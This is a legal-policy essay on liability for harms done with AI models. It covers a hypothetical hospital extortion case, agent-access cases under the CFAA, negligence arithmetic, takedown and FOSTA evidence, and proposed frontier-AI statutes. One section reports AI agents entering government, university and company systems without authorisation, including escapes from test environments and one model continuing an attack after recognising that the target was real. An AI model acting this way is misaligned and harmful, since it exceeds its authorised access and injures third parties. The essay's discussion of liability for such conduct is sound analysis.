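The developer of a hosted model can also monitor how people use it, which Sony could not do with its recorders. A telephone company could technically listen to its customers' calls, but the law generally forbids it. AI developers already scan conversations for signs of danger, so they cannot easily argue that nobody could expect them to notice such signs.

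An open-weight developer has about as much control over misuse as the publisher of an encryption program. The comparison is weaker for the help each product gives a user, because an encryption program does not produce advice on how to attack a hospital.

Developers can reply that all this describes a very useful general tool. Nearly everyone who uses one has a lawful purpose, and the hospital's own security staff may ask a model the same questions as the gang to find weaknesses first. The gang also used laptops, an internet connection and a search engine, and few people would make the suppliers of those pay. If developers had to pay for every crime committed with their models, they would raise prices and refuse more requests, which would hurt lawful users.

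This is a strong argument against holding a developer liable merely for offering or releasing a capable model. It is much weaker for the flagged account, because the developer could have suspended one customer without taking the model away from anyone else. The Supreme Court did not excuse Direct Sales for supplying Tate with morphine just because other doctors used it properly.

### An agent that breaks in on its own

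An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software such as a web browser. Suppose a health official asks one to compile waiting times for every hospital in the state. One hospital keeps its figures on a private system. The agent enters that system without permission and accidentally causes the same four-day shutdown. The official never asked it to enter the system.

OpenAI's agents have behaved similarly. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) cites a New York Times report that they hacked or tried to break into government and university websites, without instructions to do so, in at least four additional incidents in 2026. Some of the agents had only simple data-retrieval tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had also exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites while working on a task about Iowa cancer statistics.

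Without the gang, the rules on secondary liability do not fit the hospital case, because the official has committed no crime for the developer to encourage or assist. The patient would have to sue over the developer's own negligence or a defective design. Several defences also become weaker, because breaking into a computer is not speech, the harm did not come from information that somebody else published, and the developer cannot argue that a criminal user broke the chain of causation.

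The developer would say instead that it could not have foreseen this particular break-in. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses the argument that courts should judge foreseeability more generally. A developer may not be able to predict which system an agent will enter, but it can predict that some agents will use forbidden means to finish a task. The 2026 incidents make that harder to deny. Yao also notes that a California statute, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a defence in itself. The patient would still have to prove the rest of the claim.

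In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided who is responsible under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, when an AI agent enters a website. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity under the CFAA and a similar California law over the Assistant, an agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. The Assistant went into users' password-protected Amazon accounts to shop for them and did not identify itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). In March a trial judge had ordered Perplexity to stop, because Amazon had not authorised the access even if its customers had.

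The Ninth Circuit set that order aside. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to the law firm WSGR. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person" and holding that Perplexity's users, rather than Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers. The judges worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

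According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity therefore did more than supply a program. The law professor Eric Goldman, who added comments to McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at what providers do for their users. He warns that a provider could cross an undefined line and become the party legally responsible for the access.

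Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the extortion gang, not the developer, would be accessing the hospital's computers. That reasoning fits the health official badly, because Perplexity's customers had chosen to shop on Amazon and had accounts there, whereas the official did not know that the agent had entered the hospital's system. The CFAA's main offences require intentional access, so perhaps neither the official nor the developer broke that law. The patient could still sue for negligence, because the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what its agent did.

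When a developer is testing its own model, the model can cause harm without any misuse by a user. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into three organisations during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor had left a connection open. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while another stopped.

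No customer took part in these tests, so an injured organisation would sue the developer directly for negligence. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs during the tests could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely. That would help the organisation prove negligence, though the contractor might share the blame. A criminal case would be much harder, because there is no evidence that either company wanted its models to attack outsiders.

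Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security executive, told the Associated Press that a useful comparison might be a tiger owner who fails to lock the cage. The comparison is harsher than Nelson suggests, because under the traditional rule the owner is liable for injuries the tiger causes even if the cage had a good lock. Some proposals for frontier models would adopt a similar rule.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, initially made demands of OpenAI instead of suing, including one for the records of what OpenAI's agents did, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. By the end of September, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

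### Judging software that has no intentions

Many of the rules in the hospital case depend on what somebody knew or wanted, but a model has no state of mind in the legal sense. Henderson and colleagues worry that nobody will be liable for some harmful outputs, because the developer did not know about the reply and the user trusted it. They would judge an AI system "objectively, not subjectively". A developer would be liable for a false statement about someone only if the developer had not used standard practices to reduce that risk. They proposed this for defamation, so applying it to a break-in extends their proposal.

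The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue more broadly in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that if liability depends on intention, a company could avoid it by using software to do things that would make a human employee liable. They therefore propose holding the people and companies that design and use AI systems to objective standards, such as reasonable care. The law sometimes does this already by presuming that people intend the foreseeable results of their actions.

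Their approach works well for negligence and for the health official's agent. It is less attractive for aiding and abetting, because the intent requirement protects merchants who sell to everyone and know that a few customers are criminals. A court could keep that protection and still ask, in a negligence claim, whether the developer of the hosted model responded reasonably to the flagged account.

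In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), published by the research organisation RAND, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that under existing law, developers who neglect the industry's leading safety practices could face substantial liability, including for carelessly testing or storing a model. They were much less sure how courts would treat misuse by third parties, and expected states to differ. The hospital case supports their caution, because the claim for aiding and abetting could succeed in one state and fail in another on the same facts.

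Yao focuses on dividing responsibility between the user and the developer. A court would use the record of the interaction to find where the agent departed from its authorised task. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos and woke to find that it had agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. He had authorised it to contact people but not to spend that money.

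Yao compares an agent that drifts from its task with an employee who leaves work to run a private errand, for which the employer is normally not liable. But the health official's agent broke into the hospital's system to finish the job it had been given, and employers can be liable when employees use forbidden methods to do their work. Under this comparison, the official's department might therefore be liable for a danger that the developer was better able to prevent. Yao also looks to product liability, which puts more of the responsibility on the developer.

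In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) doubt that courts can always separate what the person contributed from what the machine did. Where courts cannot, Mukherjee and Chang would apply strict liability or a no-fault scheme instead of trying to identify the cause. In the hospital case, the logs, if they survive, would show what the official asked for and what the agent did next. Without them, the patient might be unable to prove even that an agent had caused the shutdown.

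## What safeguards each liability rule encourages

The developer in the hospital case decided what to spend on safety long before the patient sued. A company that cares only about profit will buy a safeguard that costs less than the liability it is likely to avoid. The amount of that liability depends on the liability rule and on how much the company could pay.

### The arithmetic of precaution

Negligence law has a formula for how much care is reasonable. Judge Learned Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. He compared the burden of keeping someone on board with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Under this formula, a company should buy a safeguard if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

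Suppose a $20 million safeguard cuts the chance of a $50 billion loss from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. That reduces the expected loss by 0.001 × $50 billion, or $50 million, so a reasonable developer would buy the safeguard.

A developer with only $5 billion to lose has no financial reason to buy the $20 million safeguard. Under strict liability, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves it $5 million, because it cannot pay out more than it has. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if the accident happens, so the safeguard would remove its whole expected liability. That liability is 0.2 per cent of $5 billion, or $10 million, which is only half the safeguard's cost.

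Economists call such a company judgment-proof. The incentive weakens in the same way when victims have trouble proving their case. If they could prove it only one time in ten, even a developer able to pay the full $50 billion would expect to save no more than $10 million.

Good evidence from the oil industry shows that companies respond to this incentive. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a 2001 Texas rule that made drillers insure against damage they could not pay for themselves. Insurers charged more to drillers with bad safety records. Small drillers then broke water-protection rules noticeably less often, while large ones behaved much as before, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). This was partly because the worst small drillers left the business. Insurers could judge a driller by its past violations, but they have no comparable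 record for pricing coverage of a $50 billion AI disaster.

The risk of losing customers can also make a company careful, but mainly when its product hurts the people who buy it. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market pressure is much weaker for catastrophic accidents that injure people who are not customers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the point is sound. The stroke patient never chose the model that the gang used and cannot punish its developer by switching to a competitor.

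The user who does the harm often cannot pay either. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) models a platform that connects companies with the public. The platform does not need to be liable if harmful companies can pay for all the damage they do. If they cannot, making the platform pay the remainder gives it a reason to investigate companies and block the harmful ones. The same reasoning supports some liability for the developer of a hosted model, if the developer can tell an extortion gang from its other customers.

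Many people use AI models through another company's product, which further divides the incentive to make the models safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses one developer that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The agencies bear the cost of a chatbot's bad advice, so they will pay more for a safer model. But the developer has to bargain over its fees and may not capture the full value of the improvement, so it may spend too little on safety. In Tsoy's analysis, a minimum safety standard increases this spending, though a strict one reduces profits and could drive the developer out of the market. The results cover routine errors, not catastrophes.

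### The same safeguard under different rules

Suppose the $20 million would pay for a system that flags users who seem to be planning crimes, and for staff to review the flags. Whether this is a good investment depends heavily on the liability rule.

Under the intent rule from *Cox*, a safeguard would save the developer almost nothing in liability costs, because lacking one does not create liability on its own. Having a lawyer check its advertisements would give the developer more legal protection. The rule discourages companies from seeking criminal customers, but it treats a developer with excellent safeguards the same as one with none if neither encourages misuse.

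Under a rule based on knowledge, buying a monitoring system could make the developer's position worse, because each flag an employee reads may later help prove that the company knew about a particular user. Wilful blindness probably does not cover a developer that chose not to monitor only because it was too expensive. That developer is more likely to be liable under a negligence rule, because a court also asks what a reasonable company would have found out.

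The system would also strengthen a claim under the control rule by making the power to supervise users easier to prove. File-sharing companies had a legal reason to adopt decentralised designs, and an AI developer could similarly reduce its control by publishing its model's weights. But for most developers, the income from hosting a model probably matters much more.

A design-defect rule gives a developer more reason to add a safeguard, especially if competitors already have one that a claimant can cite as a safer feasible design. Courts can also demand more than an industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few tug companies supplied them. Those radios already existed, whereas a developer has less legal reason to pay for research into unproven safeguards, since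 competitors can copy the results and claimants can use them to criticise its older models.

Under a conditional safe harbour, a developer will buy a monitoring system if monitoring is one of the conditions. Set conditions give the developer more certainty than a general duty to be reasonable, but it may do only what they require. Cox had a written policy on repeat infringers and still closed very few accounts. A safe harbour also works only if developers face a real threat of liability outside it, as Justice Sotomayor warned in the Cox case. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, warns against giving companies blanket immunity in exchange for certification against a standard.

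Full immunity removes the developer's legal reason to buy the system, though it might still do so out of conscience or to protect its reputation. Large platforms moderated users' posts despite Section 230's immunity, partly because advertisers did not want to appear beside abuse.

### Wrongful copyright takedowns

We can test some of these predictions against copyright's notice-and-takedown system. A service risks more by ignoring a valid complaint than by honouring a false one, so services will probably tend to remove too much.

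Researchers have tested this by sending false complaints, and the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) lists several of these experiments. In 2004 a Dutch group, Bits of Freedom, posted a well-known nineteenth-century political essay through ten internet providers and complained that it infringed copyright. Seven providers removed it, although the copyright had expired. In a smaller Oxford experiment, a British provider took down a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* without question. An American provider first asked for the formal statements that American law requires, including one made under penalty of perjury. One provider from each country is very little evidence, but the difference suggests that placing requirements on complainants can prevent some mistakes.

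*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), a larger study of real complaints, took a random sample from more than 108 million requests sent over six months. Legal researchers reviewed the sample by hand and found that nearly 30 per cent of the requests were of questionable validity. In one in 25, the material did not match the work it had supposedly copied. Most of the requests went to Google's web search, and Google was acting on 97.5 per cent of the requests it received, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*.

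Some requests were questionable only because they did not identify the work clearly enough, and the material may well have been infringing, so these figures do not mean that 30 per cent of the removals were wrong. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the sample mostly represents notices sent to Google. Google also helped to fund the study by Urban and colleagues, who say the company did not influence the methods or results. A 2018 study on the Stanford list examined requests against Israeli web pages and found that at least 88 per cent of the genuine copyright claims identified clear infringement. But two-thirds of all the requests were not about copyright, and most of those came from one abusive sender.

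In 2024, users disputed fewer than 1 per cent of the 2.2 billion claims made through YouTube's copyright-matching system, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. More than 65 per cent of those disputes ended in the uploader's favour. The undisputed claims were probably more accurate than the disputed ones, because people with a good case are more likely to object.

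The studies support the prediction that services remove some lawful material to avoid liability, but they do not show how much. According to the Stanford list, many of the researchers had a particular interest in protecting free expression, and there is much less research on unlawful material that services fail to remove.

### The 2018 sex-trafficking exception

Congress increased platforms' liability much more abruptly in 2018 with a law known as FOSTA. It removed Section 230 immunity for some sex-trafficking claims and made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards the site's contribution to sex trafficking.

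Craigslist, a general classified-advertising site, closed its entire American personals section two days after Congress passed FOSTA, before the law took effect. Advertisements for commercial sex dominated the section, but people also used it to look for ordinary dates. Two weeks later, the Justice Department seized Backpage, the largest site for sex advertisements. Prosecutors relied on older laws because the president had not yet signed FOSTA.

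*Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the results of FOSTA. Many site operators moved abroad, and buyers and sellers spread across more sites, which made evidence harder to collect. By March 2021, prosecutors had brought only one case under the crime FOSTA created, partly because older laws already worked well. No victim had won damages under FOSTA's new provision. GAO could not separate the law's effects from those of the Backpage seizure because the two events happened five days apart.

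Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, compared 153 cities with different levels of advertising on Craigslist and Backpage before the closures. Any effect should have been largest in the cities that relied most on the two sites. The researchers found no effect on prostitution arrests, recorded trafficking cases, rapes or killings of women. Within six months, advertising on other sites had replaced nearly all of the lost advertising, and about 75 per cent of the increase went to sites outside American jurisdiction. The study is stronger evidence about closing two websites than about FOSTA as a whole, and records of trafficking are incomplete.

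*Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, a later draft by three of the same researchers and a colleague, suggests the opposite. Zeng, Chen and colleagues found that prices for the youngest group of sex workers rose by 7 to 17 per cent relative to prices for older groups, which they interpret as a sign that fewer minors were being sold. The review sites they used did not list anyone as under 18, so they had to infer who might be a minor. The draft is undated and marked as not for citation, so it deserves less weight than the city study.

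The closures also affected adults who were not trafficked. A nationwide survey of sex workers by Melissa Ditmore and colleagues found that platforms often removed them or limited their access, according to *Deplatforming puts sex workers at risk, study says* (2024). Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* cites research suggesting that the law probably put sex workers in more danger. The city study found no increase in violence, but it counted crimes against the whole population and could easily have missed a change in such a small group.

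A general-purpose company may respond to liability by dropping an entire service that earns it little, while people who still want the service go elsewhere. Similarly, if lawsuits made it too risky to answer questions about drug doses, the developer of a mainstream chatbot might block all such answers, and some users would turn to a foreign service or a downloaded model with weaker safeguards.

### Implants and medical devices

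Research on medical products shows that it matters which company has to pay. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. Around the same time, lawsuits over silicone breast implants named the silicone suppliers. Large suppliers began to withdraw from the implant market, which accounted for only a small part of their sales.

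Galasso and Luo (2019) measured the effect on other implants, such as heart valves and replacement joints, in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, a draft of a paper published in 2022. They compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices. It also fell at American companies relative to foreign ones, which could buy materials elsewhere more easily. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that did not help to design or make the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

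The researchers estimated the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they did not subtract the harm that unsafe devices might have caused. Their findings are still a serious reason for caution about suing suppliers. The developer of a general-purpose model is in DuPont's position when a small medical company builds a product with the model and cannot pay for the injuries the product causes. The developer might then stop serving medical companies. The comparison is weaker if the model writes the harmful advice, because the developer can improve the model, whereas DuPont did not design the implants.

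Suing the device makers themselves did more limited harm to innovation. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), the same researchers, Galasso and Luo, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was a defendant, it was about 40 per cent less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the category under litigation. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, long enough to cover many generations of AI models. But applications recovered soon afterwards, other product categories were unaffected, and patenting did not fall. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were also safer, judging by reports of deaths and injuries.

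A 1993 study of large American companies in the 1980s found that those with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. This does not prove that liability caused the spending, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that liability always discourages new products. The medical evidence suggests that liability works best when it falls on a company that can make the product safer.

### Evidence of care and evidence of knowledge

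AI developers already use several safeguards that could help either side in court.

| Safeguard | How it could show care | How it could show knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The developer trained the model not to help with foreseeable crimes | Repeated refusals to one user show that the software detected danger |
| Misuse monitoring | The developer looked for abuse and acted on what it found | A flag that staff have read shows what they knew about that user |
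| Identity checks | A banned user cannot easily open another account | The developer can connect a warning to a particular person |
| Tiered access to stronger models | The developer kept dangerous abilities from people it had not vetted | The restriction shows that it considered those abilities dangerous |
| Incident reports | The developer investigated failures and corrected them | A report fixes the date by which it knew of a problem |
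| Decisions to release weights | The developer tested the model first and withheld it if the danger was serious | Test results show what it knew if it released the model anyway |

A developer's response to a flag will often determine which side benefits from it. A flag followed by a prompt suspension is mostly evidence of care, while the same flag left unanswered for three weeks is evidence of both knowledge and carelessness. The two columns also matter to different claims. Proof that a developer knew its model could help hackers supports the argument that an attack was foreseeable, but it does not show that the developer knew about a particular gang.

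A provider that checks users' identities cannot argue, as Cox did, that it could not tell who was using an account. But the checks collect sensitive information, and someone with a stolen passport can get past them. A court applying the negligence formula would have to count the loss of privacy as part of the burden of the checks. They are easier to justify for a model with unusual hacking abilities than for one that corrects spelling.

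Tiered access gives a developer a better chance of knowing its riskiest customers, but approving customers creates a responsibility to vet them properly. A company that gives a powerful model to a supposed security researcher without checking the application would look worse than one that sells an ordinary subscription to a stranger. A specific legal duty can lead even a reluctant company to control access, as New Jersey's statute did with Defense Distributed.

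The most difficult incentive concerns incident reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites evidence from cyber insurance that companies bury investigation findings because a claimant could use them to prove negligence. Lawyers may then become more useful to a company than safety engineers, and other companies cannot learn from the failure. The paper recommends disclosure requirements and a government database that accepts anonymous reports. A narrow rule that kept such reports out of court would encourage companies to be candid, though victims would still need access to the underlying facts.

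For the same reason, companies may hesitate to fix a problem. Galasso and Luo note that claimants may use a redesign as evidence that the original product was defective, so lawyers advise companies to think carefully before changing a product during litigation. The federal rules of evidence generally prevent claimants from using later improvements to prove negligence or a defect, but state rules vary. California's Supreme Court held in 1974 that the state's rule does not apply to strict product liability. The coordinated ChatGPT cases are in California, so OpenAI has reason to worry about how a jury would view later changes to the chatbot.

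The decision to release weights differs from the other safeguards because the developer cannot correct it later. Careful testing before release could help the developer show that it acted reasonably, but could also produce evidence that makes the release look reckless. A developer worried only about liability for known risks would therefore test less. Testing less is risky under a negligence rule, because a court could find that any reasonable developer would have tested a powerful model before releasing it.

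### Refusing too much and favouring large companies

The main objection to broader liability is that developers would make their models less useful. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), written for the free-speech group FIRE, argues that developers cannot review every answer as a newspaper reviews its articles. They would have to use imprecise tools and might exclude whole subjects. Models would first become less useful for practical questions, such as which chemicals can safely clean a bathroom, because a wrong answer can injure someone.

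The takedown studies and Craigslist's response to FOSTA make this a realistic concern. A person injured after a harmful answer may sue for millions of dollars, but someone who gets no answer to a reasonable question will rarely have a claim. In one experiment on the Stanford list, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec gave creators access to an outside body that could make a platform pay for a wrongful removal, and the number of correct decisions rose significantly. This suggests a partial remedy for takedowns, but a similar remedy would be much harder to provide for millions of refused chatbot questions.

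One reply is that the negligence formula already counts lost usefulness. Suppose a filter costs $1 million to build and prevents $5 million of expected harm, but also blocks a million lawful requests worth $10 each to users. Its total cost is $11 million, so a court applying the formula correctly would not require it. But a jury sees the injured person, not the million users whose requests the filter would have blocked. The developer may also install the filter anyway, because it pays for injuries but bears only part of users' losses from blocked requests.

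Competition provides some protection against excessive refusals, because a chatbot that refuses ordinary questions will lose customers to one that answers them. A video site loses little when it removes one person's clip. This pressure is weaker if the leading developers all face the same lawsuits and adopt the same restrictions. Henderson and colleagues oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability, and want the law to encourage investment in specific technical safeguards. That approach would favour legal claims about a flagged account or a known fault over claims that a model should never have discussed a subject.

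Repeated warnings that a model was helping with crimes might make further harm foreseeable, but Tone argues that courts should still hesitate to impose a duty that restricts speech. This argument is more persuasive when the duty would restrict general information than when it would apply only to a single flagged account.

Liability may also favour large companies. A $20 million monitoring system costs 20 cents per user for a developer with 100 million users, but $20 per user for one with a million. Large companies can also afford lawyers to fight weak claims. The Stanford list notes that small services without a legal budget are especially likely to remove material without questioning the takedown complaint.

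Small companies have an advantage, however, because they can lose only what they own. A start-up with $10 million has much less to lose from a $50 billion disaster than a company worth a trillion dollars, even if their models are equally dangerous. Texas reduced this advantage when it required drillers to buy insurance, and most of the production that small drillers lost moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Oil from a large driller is much the same as oil from a small one, so customers lost little. The loss could be greater in AI if the small developers that closed were the ones producing specialised models or finding faults in the large companies' systems.

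## Liability rules proposed for frontier models

Legislatures, unlike courts, can order a whole industry to buy insurance, as Texas did with its oil drillers. They can also replace the rules that judges have borrowed from older disputes. Legislators and scholars have proposed several liability rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Some would protect developers from suits over their users' crimes, and others would make developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care.

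### A shield for developers

On 20 March 2026, the White House (2026) published recommendations for a federal AI law. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". States could still enforce "laws of general applicability", including those that prevent fraud and protect children and consumers. The recommendations have no legal force unless Congress enacts them.

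This rule would clearly bar a state from fining a developer just because a customer had used its model to commit fraud. Its effect on an ordinary lawsuit is much less clear. In the hospital case, the stroke patient would argue that negligence law applies to everyone and that the claim concerns the developer's own carelessness. The developer could reply that the exception protects a state's power to enforce its laws, not a private person's right to sue, and that damages are a kind of penalty. In a 2008 case about a balloon catheter, the Supreme Court held that the duties behind a damages claim can count as state requirements, which a federal statute can displace.

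State laws written specifically for AI can be similarly hard to classify. California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have protocols for users in crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* treats this as a design rule and notes that the White House itself wants some design rules for services that children use. A state law requiring developers to monitor for misuse could also be classed as a design rule, but a developer would call it a penalty for what users do.

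The White House's shield would depend on who committed the crime, whereas Section 230 depends on who supplied the information. A developer could therefore use the shield even for text that its own model wrote. Proskauer, a law firm, says the proposal would serve a similar purpose to Section 230 by separating a model's developer from its users' bad acts. The shield is narrower than Section 230 in other ways, since it would limit only state law and would not help a developer when no third party had broken the law. Suits over a user's suicide could continue, as could one over the health official's agent, which broke into a hospital system without being asked.

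Critics disagree about whether the exception for general laws would protect victims. Just Security calls the exception a bait-and-switch, because it would leave victims with product law and negligence, and AI developers already deny liability under both. This is a good reason for states to want their own laws, but judges can disagree with the developers, as Judge Conway did at an early stage of the Character.AI case. Tech Policy Press objects more broadly that Congress would repeat its mistake with Section 230, which courts read so widely that platforms had little reason to control toxic content.

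There is also a constitutional objection. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors. A law that only told states not to legislate might therefore be invalid. Congress could probably satisfy that requirement by giving developers a federal right not to be sued over certain crimes, much as it did for gun makers in 2005.

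### What Congress has done

On 1 July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a broader proposal, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, from a budget bill. The White House wanted its new framework enacted by the end of 2026, but Republicans disagreed among themselves about liability. Two days before the framework appeared, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill that followed most of the administration's priorities. According to Alston & Bird, the draft differed from the administration's position on developers' liability and would have repealed Section 230.

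In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) published a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating the development of models, but not their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called it the best federal attempt so far at governing frontier AI but opposed passing it as written. He wanted it to override fewer state laws and give the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

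The bill that followed in July is narrower. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would stop states from imposing new disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk. It expressly preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, and its section on state law omits the White House's clause about third parties. The patient's negligence claim would therefore survive. A state could probably also pass a special liability rule for AI, because such a rule would not require developers to disclose, audit or report anything.

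The bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside organisations to assess their safety practices, and it would limit those auditors' liability. If an audited model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the auditor only for death or serious injury, and only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that had met its obligations under the bill and the regulations could not be held liable. There is a case for some protection, because few firms would audit a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But under these rules a careless auditor would risk little beyond losing its licence.

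The bill was still before House committees when Democrats won both chambers in November. They take control in January 2027, when every pending bill lapses. Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. President Trump can still veto a bill, so neither side can legislate alone. The White House's shield now looks unlikely to pass on its own, though Democrats might accept some version of it in exchange for federal safety rules.

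### Protection in return for a safety plan

Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have protected developers from liability for "critical harm" if they published certain documents. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it in February 2026. The bill covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than $100 million of computing, to train. It defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

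A developer would not be liable for such a harm if it met these conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety plan and followed the plan before releasing the model.
- It published a report at release that summarised its risk assessments and what it had done about the risks.

A developer could skip the second and third conditions if it foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar safety plan could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency test its models.

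Oddly, the size threshold would let the families of eight people killed with a model's help sue for negligence, while the families of 100 people killed with a biological weapon would have to prove recklessness. The bill would not have affected the hospital case, in which one patient is injured and a human gang is in charge.

The second condition is also weak because the developer has to follow its plan only "prior to the release", even though the plan must explain how it will monitor a deployed model. A company that ignored its own monitoring after release would keep its protection unless a court found it reckless.

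OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land describes this as a shift for the company, which had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. Anthropic opposed it, and told Fortune (2026) that a transparency law should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the bill's protection, which would not have covered reckless developers or smaller harms, but the bill would have removed liability for ordinary negligence in the disasters that worry people most. Even if few companies could pay for a disaster on that scale, as the bill's supporters can argue, the largest developers could pay for a good part of one, and the prospect of losing everything they own is still a reason to be careful.

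Illinois bill SB3444 missed its last committee deadline, and the senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois legislators passed a different safety bill for frontier models around the same time, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, relied on outside review instead. The state would have approved private bodies to set safety standards and certify models, and developers of certified models would have had some protection from injury suits. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, backed the bill, which stalled in the state senate. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* argues that such a shield could encourage companies to invest in meeting safety standards, even ones that no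 legislature has adopted.

The main danger is that certifiers would compete for developers' business by being lenient. A certificate is also weak evidence of how a company will behave afterwards. The developer in the hospital case could have held one and still left the gang's account open for three weeks.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower federal version in June 2025. Her RISE Act would protect developers from liability when doctors, lawyers and other professionals make mistakes while using AI, provided the developer publishes details of how the model works and performs. Because the bill covers cases where a trained person stands between the model and the victim, it barely addresses criminal misuse.

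### A duty to prevent catastrophes

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Only the state could have sued developers for breaching that duty, although victims could have cited the breach in their own negligence suits.

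Open-weight developers had particular reason to object because a developer would have remained responsible for altered copies of its model unless someone else had spent at least $10 million on retraining. The extortion gang in the hospital case would have spent far less to remove the model's refusals, so the original developer would still have been responsible.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

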